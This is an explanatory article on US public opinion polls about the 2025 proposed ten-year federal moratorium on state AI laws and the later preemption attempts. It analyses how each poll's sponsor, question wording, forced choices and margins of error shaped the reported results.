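# Public opinion polling on the federal moratorium on state AI laws

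## The proposed ten-year ban and how to read polls about it

The federal moratorium on state AI laws was a 2025 proposal in the US Congress to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. House Republicans wrote it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (the budget bill), the tax and spending measure at the center of President Trump's agenda. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in May, but the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1. House Republican leaders returned to the idea in November, possibly as part of the yearly defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In 2026, the moratorium's backers paired it with federal rules. Advocacy groups and industry associations commissioned polls throughout the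 debate, and each camp said the public was on its side, partly because their polls asked about different kinds of law.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows this by putting federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute what states may not do, or courts can infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes explain in *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer. Federal statutes preempt state law in banking, air travel, drugs and car safety, among other industries.

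Preemptive laws vary greatly in how much room they leave the states. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. The Clean Water Act, ChangeLab Solutions explains, overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter ones alone. A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. Adkins and colleagues illustrate it with a 2000 Supreme Court case about a Honda without a driver's airbag. The plaintiffs argued that the design was negligent under state law. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court held that a state claim that in effect required airbags would defeat that purpose. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim about a Mazda seatbelt. Federal rules gave carmakers a choice there too, but the Court allowed the claim because it did not consider that choice an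 important federal aim. Even judges can have trouble telling whether a national standard is also a ceiling.

The moratorium was neither a floor nor a ceiling, because it came with no federal rule that could serve as either. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that it would have barred state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law. Supporters argued that Congress had done this before. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which removed state barriers and taxes without replacing them with federal ones. The comparison is a little loose, because the 1996 act left a federal regulator in charge of telephone companies and the 1998 act covered only taxes.

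### The moratorium in Congress, May to July 2025

The House text barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, reproduces the full text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). "Automated decision system", the widest of the three terms, covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. That could include much software that few people would call AI.

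The ban had exceptions that let states still enforce laws that ease the adoption of AI, and any provision that carries a criminal penalty. The House added the criminal exception before passage, after talks with consumer protection groups, a committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Laws of general application, such as a ban on deceptive selling, were supposed to survive as long as they treated AI like any comparable product. Frazier and Thierer read this as a separate exception, but the drafting is less clear. An "and" joins the conditions, so read literally, a general law would also need to have the purpose of easing AI adoption.

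States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought this distinction would make little difference because few legislatures would bother to pass laws they couldn't enforce. According to her summary, a state could, for example, have prosecuted someone for spreading AI-generated sexual images of a real person, but the victim would probably have lost any right under state AI law to sue.

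Critics did not always agree on which state laws the moratorium would block. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated the risk to individual laws. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely block an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law making businesses disclose their use of AI, and might block a Texas privacy law. New Hampshire's limits on its own agencies' use of AI would likely survive, in Haykel's view, because they did not touch interstate commerce, but Cantwell listed them among the laws that would be blocked. A poll question that describes the moratorium in one sentence leaves out these differences between laws and the disagreement about them.

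The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, largely on party lines, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass fiscal legislation without the 60 votes senators often need to end debate. This created a problem for the moratorium because the Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of reconciliation bills.

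Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His June 5 text required states to hold off enforcing AI laws for ten years if they wanted money from a $42.45 billion federal broadband program. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, the Senate drafters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause." In late June Cruz released a revision that added $500 million for AI infrastructure, and said that only states drawing on the new fund would have to comply. Cantwell disagreed, arguing in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the revised wording reached the whole broadband program, because states had not yet passed any of the money on to the companies that would build the networks, and the text blocked them from doing so until they certified the pause. No court ruled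 on the dispute. Either way, a pollster who asked in late June about a law to "block" the states was describing the House text more closely than the version then before the Senate.

The Senate parliamentarian accepted Cruz's approach, but Republicans outside Washington opposed it. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about child safety and privacy laws, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed during the final all-night round of amendments. Blackburn and Cantwell then moved to strike the provision, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with only Thom Tillis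 of North Carolina against. Trump signed the bill without it on July 4.

That tally does not measure how many senators opposed preemption, since Cruz himself was one of the 99. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) celebrates the result but says that hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that a patchwork of state laws would be burdensome. Frazier and Thierer pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the great majority of them in the states, and warned that startups would struggle to comply with different rules in each state. Supporters also thought that state overregulation would slow American developers competing with China. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) describes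 this argument before arguing against it.

Opponents said that people would lose existing protections, such as those against deepfakes or biased hiring software, and that no federal law would replace them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop" in an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

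The two sides disagreed less about uniformity than this suggests. Haykel grants that consistent national rules would help small firms and American competitiveness. The main dispute was whether existing consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law could provide most of the protection needed without the state AI laws. Frazier and Thierer thought it could, but their critics disagreed.

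### Reading a poll about preemption

A poll's population is the group it is meant to represent. Polls of adults cover everyone aged 18 and over, including many people who never vote. Polls of registered voters leave out anyone who isn't registered, and polls of likely voters include only those the pollster expects to vote. Each step brings the sample closer to the people who elect Congress but adds some guesswork, because respondents sometimes say they are registered when they aren't, and turnout models can be wrong. The Institute for Family Studies instead polled people who had voted in 2024.

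The sponsor of a poll, here the institute, pays for it and usually has a say in the questions, while the pollster, here YouGov, finds the respondents and collects the answers. A sponsor with a position, as the institute had, can still publish sound numbers, but it also decides what to ask and which answers to put in the press release. Readers can check these choices against the toplines, the document that gives the exact questions with the overall results. Good toplines also show the order of the questions, which can affect the answers. In a 2003 survey described in the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, support for legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married ones was 37 percent when the question came without a lead-in and 45 percent when it followed a question about same-sex marriage itself.

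The choice of answers matters at least as much. The institute asked whether people supported or opposed legislation in Congress to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years," and offered two degrees of support, two of opposition, and "not sure." A forced choice gives two options and no "not sure." Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 percent oppose a proposal, 25 percent support it and 30 percent are unsure. If "not sure" is removed and the unsure split evenly, the result is 60 to 40 against. The lead is still 20 points, but opponents can advertise a clear majority instead of a plurality (the largest share, but less than half). If two-thirds of the unsure choose support instead, the result is 55 to 45 against. Converting one version to the other requires knowing how the undecided would split, and many people may be undecided about an obscure clause in a very long bill.

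Some pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree. This favors the statement, because some respondents, especially those who know less about the subject, tend to agree with almost anything. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. Pew recommends asking people to choose between two opposing statements, which removes this bias, though the sponsor still writes both statements. Pew also warns against double negatives, which arise easily in questions about the moratorium because a person who wants state AI laws has to oppose a law against them.

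A party cue is wording that tells respondents which party or politician backs a proposal. Someone who has never heard of the moratorium can still answer a question about "President Trump's plan" based on their opinion of the president, which tends to widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The institute's question did not name a party or president, so its results by party better reflect opinion of the proposal itself but are a weaker guide to how voters would react once a campaign attached names to it.

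Including an argument in a poll question can change the answers substantially. In January 2003, Pew found that 68 percent favored military action in Iraq, but support was 43 percent when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Mentioning a "patchwork" or "protecting children" can similarly affect answers to a question on state AI laws. A question can also omit details needed to interpret the answers. A voter who supports "one national standard" may be picturing a floor, which would let California set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would override California's rules, and the answer can't show which unless the question specifies.

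Error from chance is smaller than a 25-point swing like that one, and it has the advantage that anyone can calculate it. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would move a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people it is roughly

98 ÷ √n percentage points.

The 98 is 1.96 times 50. The 1.96 is how many standard errors cover 95 percent of chance variation, and the 50 reflects an even split of opinion, where the uncertainty is greatest. For 1,022 voters, the square root is about 32 and the margin about 3 points. For the institute's 763 voters, the margin is about 3.5. Because the margin depends on the square root of the sample size, quadrupling the sample only halves it. If a poll includes 300 Republicans, the margin on their answers is about 5.7 points, so a result of 52 percent among them is compatible with true support anywhere from about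 46 to 58 percent.

These margins apply to a single percentage. The margin on a lead, the gap between two answers, is nearly twice as large, because a sample that happens to include too many people who give one answer tends to include too few who give the other. The Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a 5-point lead in a poll with a 3-point margin, where the true gap could be anywhere from 11 points ahead to 1 point behind. When many respondents answer "not sure", the margin on the lead is somewhat smaller. In the invented 45-to-25 poll, with 1,022 respondents, it would be about 5 points instead of 6.

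Weighting widens both margins. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to match the population on traits such as age and education, which makes the results less precise because they depend more on fewer people. If weighting raised the variance by half, the 3-point margin for 1,022 voters would grow to nearly 4. Some published margins don't include this adjustment. Polls of people who volunteered to take surveys online require even more caution because the formula assumes random selection, so some pollsters report no margin for them.

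## May to July 2025: polls during the fight over the budget bill

Between May 20 and June 18, 2025, three pollsters asked voters about state and national AI laws. Two found that voters opposed blocking state laws by more than two to one, and the third found that about three-quarters favored a single national AI policy. The sponsors of all three had taken sides on the moratorium. The results among Republicans mattered most. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in late June that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats already wanted the moratorium removed from the bill, and only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them.

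### Two polls on blocking the states

Echelon Insights, a firm co-founded by the Republican pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson, ran the first poll for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. It surveyed 1,022 voters on May 20–22, finishing on the day the House passed the budget bill. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59 percent opposed including a provision in the bill that would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Mahoning Matters' news report *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* says 25 percent supported it, which leaves 16 percent with no opinion. Republicans opposed the provision by 50 percent to 31.

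A June 18 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about a ten-year block on state AI laws, without mentioning the budget bill. The institute reported that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent were in favor and 27 percent were unsure. Thirty-six percent strongly opposed the legislation, and 7 percent strongly supported it.

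Opponents of the moratorium outnumbered supporters by 34 points in Echelon's poll and 37 in YouGov's. Echelon's question tied the moratorium to the budget bill, which Democrats disliked for many other reasons, and that could have inflated the opposition. YouGov's question left the bill out, and the lead was no smaller. The gap among Republicans in Echelon's poll (19 points) was also close to the gap among Trump voters in YouGov's (21 points).

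Trump voters were less settled than the Institute for Family Studies' headline claim of bipartisan opposition suggests. The institute's charts show that a plurality of them, 44 percent, opposed the moratorium, while 23 percent favored it and 33 percent were unsure. Among Harris voters, 65 percent were opposed, 14 percent in favor and 20 percent unsure. If Trump voters made up about half the sample, the margin of error on the 21-point lead for opposition among them is roughly 8 points, so the lead is larger than the margin of error.

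Age made more difference. Voters aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by 70 percent to 10, while 45 percent of those over 65 opposed it. The institute advertised the first result as "7 to 1", but that ratio is sensitive to small changes in support. With 13 percent in favor instead of 10, it would be about 5 to 1. Opposition also rose with income, from 49 percent among voters with family incomes under $50,000 to 67 percent among those at $120,000 or more. Support stayed between 18 and 20 percent in every bracket, so the share who were unsure fell as income rose. This suggests that voters who form an opinion on the moratorium tend to oppose it, but the evidence is weak because the poll compares different people instead of following the same people as they learn more.

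Most respondents were probably hearing of the moratorium for the first time. Even Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the budget bill in the House, wrote on June 3 that she had not known the provision was in it and would otherwise have voted no (Poynter, 2025). Neither poll tested the Senate version, which tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, although the institute acknowledged in its write-up that states now had a "choice."

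Echelon also asked voters whether they agreed with several statements, and agreement was higher than opposition to the provision itself. Eighty-one percent agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade," while 11 percent disagreed. By comparison, 59 percent opposed the provision. Among Republicans, 78 percent agreed with the statement and 50 percent opposed the provision. Since 25 percent of all voters supported the provision and only 11 percent disagreed with the statement, at least 14 percent supported the moratorium but did not disagree with an argument against it. The 59 percent is the better measure of opposition because the statement opens with a claim almost nobody disputes, describes the moratorium in its opponents' words and comes with no opposing statement to choose instead.

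The same caution applies to the other statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology and that Congress should not take that right away. Eighty-one percent agreed that Congress should not ban state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online.

Fifty-two percent said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15 percent said it made them more likely. The 52 percent may include people who would never have supported the bill and chose "less likely" to show dislike of the provision, so the figure doesn't measure how many supporters the bill lost over the moratorium.

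Echelon also found that 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Asked whom they trusted more to regulate it appropriately, 53 percent chose state and local leaders and 15 percent chose lawmakers in Washington.

The announcement gives results for Republicans but not for Democrats, and it omits the order of the questions. The order could matter because the poll also asked about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content, which worried 93 percent of voters. Voters who had just answered that question might have been less willing to stop states from regulating AI.

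### A poll on one national policy

TechNet, an association of technology executives, hired Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters online on June 3–4. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) contains the full toplines, with every question in order, so this is the easiest of the three polls to check and to criticize. The central question asked whether voters would prefer, "even if neither is exactly right," a single national development policy around AI or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies." Respondents chose the national policy by 71 percent to 29. After nine more questions, they were given the same choice again and favored the national policy by 76 to 24.

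| Question, in the order asked | Result |
|---|---|
| A single national standard is important so that America can set standards for the world | 63% agreed |
| One national policy or 50 state policies (first time) | 71% national, 29% state |
| Over 1,000 state bills will make it harder to beat adversaries like China | 67% concerned |
| A national standard gives startups a chance against bigger companies | 68% agreed |
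| Easy innovation for small firms helps the US avoid being overtaken by China | 62% agreed |
| Fifty changing sets of state laws would make development harder for smaller companies | 69% agreed |
| Individual states should not control AI development for the whole country | 63% agreed |
| National standards are crucial for compliance and can still let states address their residents' concerns | 70% agreed |
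| Which would create more AI jobs, one set of rules or fifty? | 73% one, 27% fifty |
| Startups will struggle with conflicting state laws | 67% concerned |
| State and local authorities may lack the knowledge to spot security vulnerabilities and should not set national security standards | 69% agreed |
| One national policy or 50 state policies (second time) | 76% national, 24% state |

Only the question about startups struggling included an argument for the states, that federal regulation is too slow, but voters could answer it only by saying how concerned they were about conflicting state laws. The final question included a statement that people sometimes change their minds during a survey, which made it easy for voters to change their answers.

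Support for a national policy rose only from 71.3 to 75.6 percent after the series of arguments, a net gain of 88 respondents, or about one in 23. But respondents had also encountered some arguments before they first chose. Morning Consult had just asked them how concerning it was that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, and whether a national standard would help America lead the world.

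The forced choice probably did more to produce the result. Respondents could not answer "no opinion," which 22 percent had chosen on the previous question. Voters who wanted both levels of government to make rules, as 73 percent did in Echelon's poll, had to pick one. The state option also sounds burdensome because it uses the word "mandating" and the number fifty.

Neither option mentioned a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws, or that Congress had no national policy ready to replace them. The question also didn't specify whether the national policy would be a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Respondents' agreement that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents" suggests that many did not expect a national policy to exclude the states. At least three in five of those who chose the national policy the second time must have agreed with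 that statement, because 76 and 70 percent of the same sample must overlap by at least 46 percentage points. But the statement combined two claims, so some may have agreed mainly with the part about compliance.

TechNet did not publish the two main results by party. Its summary says only that, unless otherwise noted, findings in that part of the survey were consistent across parties within the margin of error.

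### Why the results are compatible

A voter can want one national AI policy and still oppose suspending state laws before that policy exists. Marsha Blackburn, who helped remove the moratorium, took this position at a joint appearance with Maria Cantwell on June 18. She said the country needed a national standard but that the states were filling the gap until it had one, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

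The polls imply that many voters agreed with her. If 59 percent opposed the moratorium and 76 percent preferred a national policy, at least 35 percent of voters held both views, assuming the two samples represent the same electorate. With the lower figures, 55 and 71 percent, the minimum is 26 percent. The true overlap is probably larger, since the minimums hold only if every voter who favored state policies also opposed the moratorium and everyone unsure about the moratorium wanted a national policy.

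TechNet asked about AI "development" policy, which a voter could reasonably take to mean rules for companies that build models, but the moratorium also covered state laws on how people use AI. A voter could want one set of rules for model builders and still think Tennessee should be able to protect singers from voice cloning.

The results on competence are the hardest to reconcile. Echelon found far more trust in state and local leaders than in Washington, while most of TechNet's respondents agreed that state and local authorities might lack technical knowledge. But TechNet's statement was about security vulnerabilities and national security standards, which people who trust their state government may still want Washington to handle. Neither side produced a poll that described the ten-year ban and found most voters in favor of it, which a real contradiction would require.

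### How each side used its numbers

Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, said the provision should be stripped from the bill because it was not a budget matter, it took away state protections without adding federal ones, and "the American people hate it." As the campaign went on, the group relied more on its most favorable results. *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025), its June announcement of a petition, cited the 81 percent who agreed with the "sidelines" statement but left out the 59 percent who opposed the provision. After the Senate vote, Steyer said that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted the state and federal governments to keep technology in family life "both cutting-edge and safe." The group had found that 73 percent of voters wanted both governments to regulate AI.

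The Institute for Family Studies released a poll aimed at a conservative audience on June 25, the day that Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, asking him to drop the moratorium. In Compact, an opinion magazine, the institute's Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden used the poll to tell those senators that they were not alone. They presented the moratorium as a threat to families and to young people already facing a poor job market, and argued that the funding condition would punish poorer Republican states while New York and California could afford to keep regulating. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, included the poll's result for Trump voters in a list of reasons why conservatives hated the proposal. Republicans could hardly dismiss the poll as a Democratic one, because its sponsor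 was conservative.

TechNet publicized the 76 percent and left out the 71 percent. In its announcement, TechNet (2025) said voters gave that answer "after hearing about options for regulating AI development," though the nine questions mostly presented arguments for one option. The announcement also said voters believed that state and local authorities do not have the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities, when voters had agreed only that they "may not" have it. In an op-ed, TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, went further and wrote that nearly seven in ten voters thought states lacked the expertise to regulate AI effectively.

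Moore (2025) used the poll to argue for the moratorium, which Moore said "gives lawmakers time to craft a national framework." But the poll didn't ask about a moratorium, so the 76 percent can't be counted as support for one. Moore also wrote that a national framework should leave states room to deal with high-risk consumer uses of AI where the law had gaps. The House text left much less room. It covered existing state laws as well as the "new" ones Moore mentioned, and it didn't require Congress to write a framework during the ten years.

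Journalists cited the opponents' polls. PolitiFact's explainer, which Poynter carried, gave Echelon's figures of 59 and 73 percent. PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025) reported the institute's poll alongside the three senators' letter.

There is little sign that officials cited the three polls. No public statement doing so has turned up from Cruz, Blackburn, Cantwell, Hawley, Edward Markey of Massachusetts or David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. At the June 18 press conference, Cantwell, Blackburn and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington talked about particular state laws and people harmed by fraud. The Senate Commerce Committee page of objections to the moratorium quoted a passage on deepfake laws from the institute's article about its poll, but left out the numbers. The excerpt of Markey's June 3 floor speech in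 Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025) was about civil rights, children and the budget rules. Cruz based his argument on competition with China. A senator may have mentioned a poll in passing during the floor debate, but polling was not a main part of any senator's public case.

Some advocates nonetheless took the 99–1 vote as a sign that the public opposed the moratorium. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said it reflected "just how unpopular" the moratorium was among voters and state leaders, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The sequence of events only weakly supports this reading. After all three polls were completed, Thune still expected some version of the moratorium to stay in the bill,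 and Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz days later. She then abandoned the deal, explaining on the floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI while the states had acted. Cruz partly blamed "outside interests," IAPP reported. Polls may have reassured some Republicans that voting against the moratorium was safe, but nothing in the public record shows that the polls changed any votes.

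### Surveys with no stake in the bill

Academic and independent pollsters, who had no position on the moratorium to promote, also asked about AI in 2025. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey in which 58 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. The researchers published the results after the Senate vote but collected the answers in April, before the moratorium was in the news, so the fight in Congress can't have influenced the answers.

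They describe the parties as being "of one mind," which is a bit strong given the 12-point gap. Their statistical analysis found no significant effect of party after accounting for other traits, but one of those traits was ideology, which overlaps heavily with party. It is safer to conclude that Republicans were somewhat less keen on strict regulation but most still wanted it. Sixty percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity. A University of Maryland survey also found support for government regulation of AI in both parties, according to Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*.

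Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness, tested the trade-off between rules and speed at the center of the industry's case. In September, Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Nine percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Maintaining the rules had the support of 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Respondents also cared about international competition, with 79 percent saying it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. TechNet had found similar concern about China but had not asked voters what they would give up to win.

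In one of Echelon's questions, 86 percent preferred protecting children online and 7 percent preferred avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. Gallup got a similar result without mentioning children, so that part of Common Sense Media's case does not depend on framing the question around them.

These results don't show whether people wanted Congress or the states to write the rules. The Massachusetts question referred only to "the government," which could mean Congress, a state legislature or both. Gallup asked who should make rules for AI companies and let people choose more than one answer. Fifty-four percent chose the US government, 53 percent said companies should agree on shared rules, and 16 percent said each company should write its own. The states were not among the options Gallup reported.

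## November and December 2025: polls during the attempt to use the defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws, this time through the defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies and TechNet then largely repeated their June polls and got almost the same results. Two other polls had more mixed results. One, for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found Republicans leaning toward state AI laws until they heard each party's argument about the defense bill. The other, a very large YouGov survey of adults, found the public almost evenly split on blocking state AI laws.

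### The defense bill and the executive order

In the week of November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. A draft executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws had also leaked. Republican leaders never published the text of their provision, so pollsters had to ask about preemption in general, without knowing how long it would last, which laws it would spare or whether federal rules would come with it.

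The attempt soon failed. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed using the defense bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported. Negotiators released the final text without preemption on December 7, and the Senate approved it on December 17. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus 2026) describes the many AI provisions that did become law, including a Defense Department ban on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a committee to plan for far more capable systems.

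On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard — not 50 discordant State ones." The order did not itself suspend any state law. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also directed White House advisers to draft preemptive legislation that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. None of the November polls included a question about preemption with those exceptions.

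### The June polls, repeated

A new YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, published in the institute's *Poll*, asked voters whether Congress should use a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. Fifty-seven percent were opposed, 19 percent in favor and 24 percent unsure. In June the figures were 55, 18 and 27. The two-point rise in opposition is smaller than the June poll's margin of error alone, so it is safest to assume that opinion did not change. The questions also differed slightly, because the June version specified a ten-year period and did not mention a military bill.

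Trump voters opposed the provision by 43 percent to 25, with 32 percent unsure, almost exactly the same as in June. Harris voters opposed it by 70 percent to 14. The institute wrote in its summary that "majorities across parties" rejected blocking the states, but only a plurality of Trump voters did.

Younger voters did seem to become more supportive of preemption. In June, those aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by 70 percent to 10. In November, they opposed preemption by 61 to 22. If each poll included about 150 people of that age, the 12-point rise in support would exceed the margin of error on the change, roughly 8 points. The figure of 150 is a guess, because the press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025), gives no sample size and offers the methodology only on request.

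Morning Consult also ran TechNet's second poll, surveying 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) repeats the June forced choice between one national policy and 50 state ones. Voters chose the national policy by 71 percent to 29, and by 75 to 25 when asked again after a dozen more questions. In June, 71 percent chose it the first time and 76 percent the second. Three of the questions in between were new and contained arguments that fragmented state rules or gaps between them would hurt national security or American competitiveness, which suited a campaign to use the defense bill. These arguments don't seem to have helped much, since support rose about 4 points between the first choice and the second in both polls.

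This time TechNet published a party split, with 76 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats choosing the national policy. That four-point gap is unusually small for a question about federal power, and it suggests that voters did not see one national policy as a Republican idea when the question had no party labels.

Morning Consult also tested two wordings of a question. It asked 958 respondents whether they agreed that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and asked the other 1,020 the same about "large states like California or Texas." Agreement was 64 percent with the first wording and 60 percent with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement rose from 17 to 23 percent, which is less likely to be due to chance. Naming large states didn't make voters more worried about them, as TechNet may have hoped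 it would. But the second wording paired a Democratic state with a Republican one, so the results can't show how Republicans would react to California alone.

### A poll that asked about both

Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters online for Demand Progress on November 24–25. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) is more useful than most toplines because it covers both blocking the states and national standards, and gives results by party. The table shows the percentage who wanted to leave states free to act, then the percentage who did not.

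| Question, in the order asked | Respondents | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 2,257 | 52–35 | 57–30 | 47–41 | 54–34 |
| Should a block on state AI policies stay out of the defense bill? (with each party's argument) | 1,842 | 48–30 | 65–16 | 32–44 | 53–27 |
| Should states be able to add rules beyond a federal standard? | 1,529 | 53–34 | 61–24 | 38–46 | 60–30 |
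| Should they still be able to if the federal standard included transparency requirements for major AI companies? | 1,468 | 56–31 | 64–22 | 44–40 | 59–30 |

The 17-point lead for state laws in the first row is well outside sampling error. The six-point lead among Republicans is not. The toplines don't give the number of Republicans, but assuming 800, the margin of error on their lead is

196 × √((0.47 + 0.41 − 0.06²) ÷ 800) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

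Weighting increases the margin of error. Tavern's published margin for the whole sample is 2.4 points, compared with 2.1 under the simple formula, which implies that weighting raised the variance by about a third. With that adjustment, the margin of error on the lead among Republicans is about 7.6 points. Republicans may therefore have been evenly divided, but the poll contains no evidence that most of them wanted to block state AI laws.

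The lead-in questions may also have increased support for the states' side. Tavern first asked whether voters trusted AI companies to prioritize safety (70 percent did not) and whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (78 percent thought so). Republicans' answers to two other early questions help explain why they were hard to persuade to support preemption. Sixty-one percent worried more that government would regulate business too much than too little, but 62 percent worried more that it would not regulate AI enough.

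The gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for the states' side grew from 10 points to 33 when Tavern described the parties' positions. In the second question in the table, Tavern told respondents that Republicans wanted preemption in the defense bill and Democrats did not. It presented the Democratic argument that essential legislation should not carry "unrelated and unpopular provisions" and the Republican argument that AI progress was essential for national security. Republicans sided with their party by 44 percent to 32 percent.

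The defense bill itself probably explains little of this swing, since the Institute for Family Studies had asked about a military spending bill without naming a party and found Trump voters opposed. The party cue and the arguments are more likely explanations, but Tavern's poll can't separate their effects because it didn't show any respondents the arguments without the party labels. The Republican answer was also easy to accept because it referred to "a policy that could increase innovation and growth" and didn't mention the states.

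Democrats also reacted to a cue. When Tavern asked about "your member of Congress" without mentioning a party, 47 percent of Democrats said they would be less likely to vote for that member if he or she supported blocking state AI laws. After Tavern described the bill as coming mainly from Trump and some Republicans, 61 percent said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member who backed it. The two questions had different answer options, which may explain part of the 14-point rise.

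Tavern's third question asked voters to choose between a national standard that states could exceed (a floor) and one they could not (a ceiling). Voters preferred the floor by 53 percent to 34. Thus 87 percent chose some national standard, but about three-fifths of them wanted states to be able to go further. TechNet's poll would have counted many of these floor supporters as backing a single national policy, which largely explains its results.

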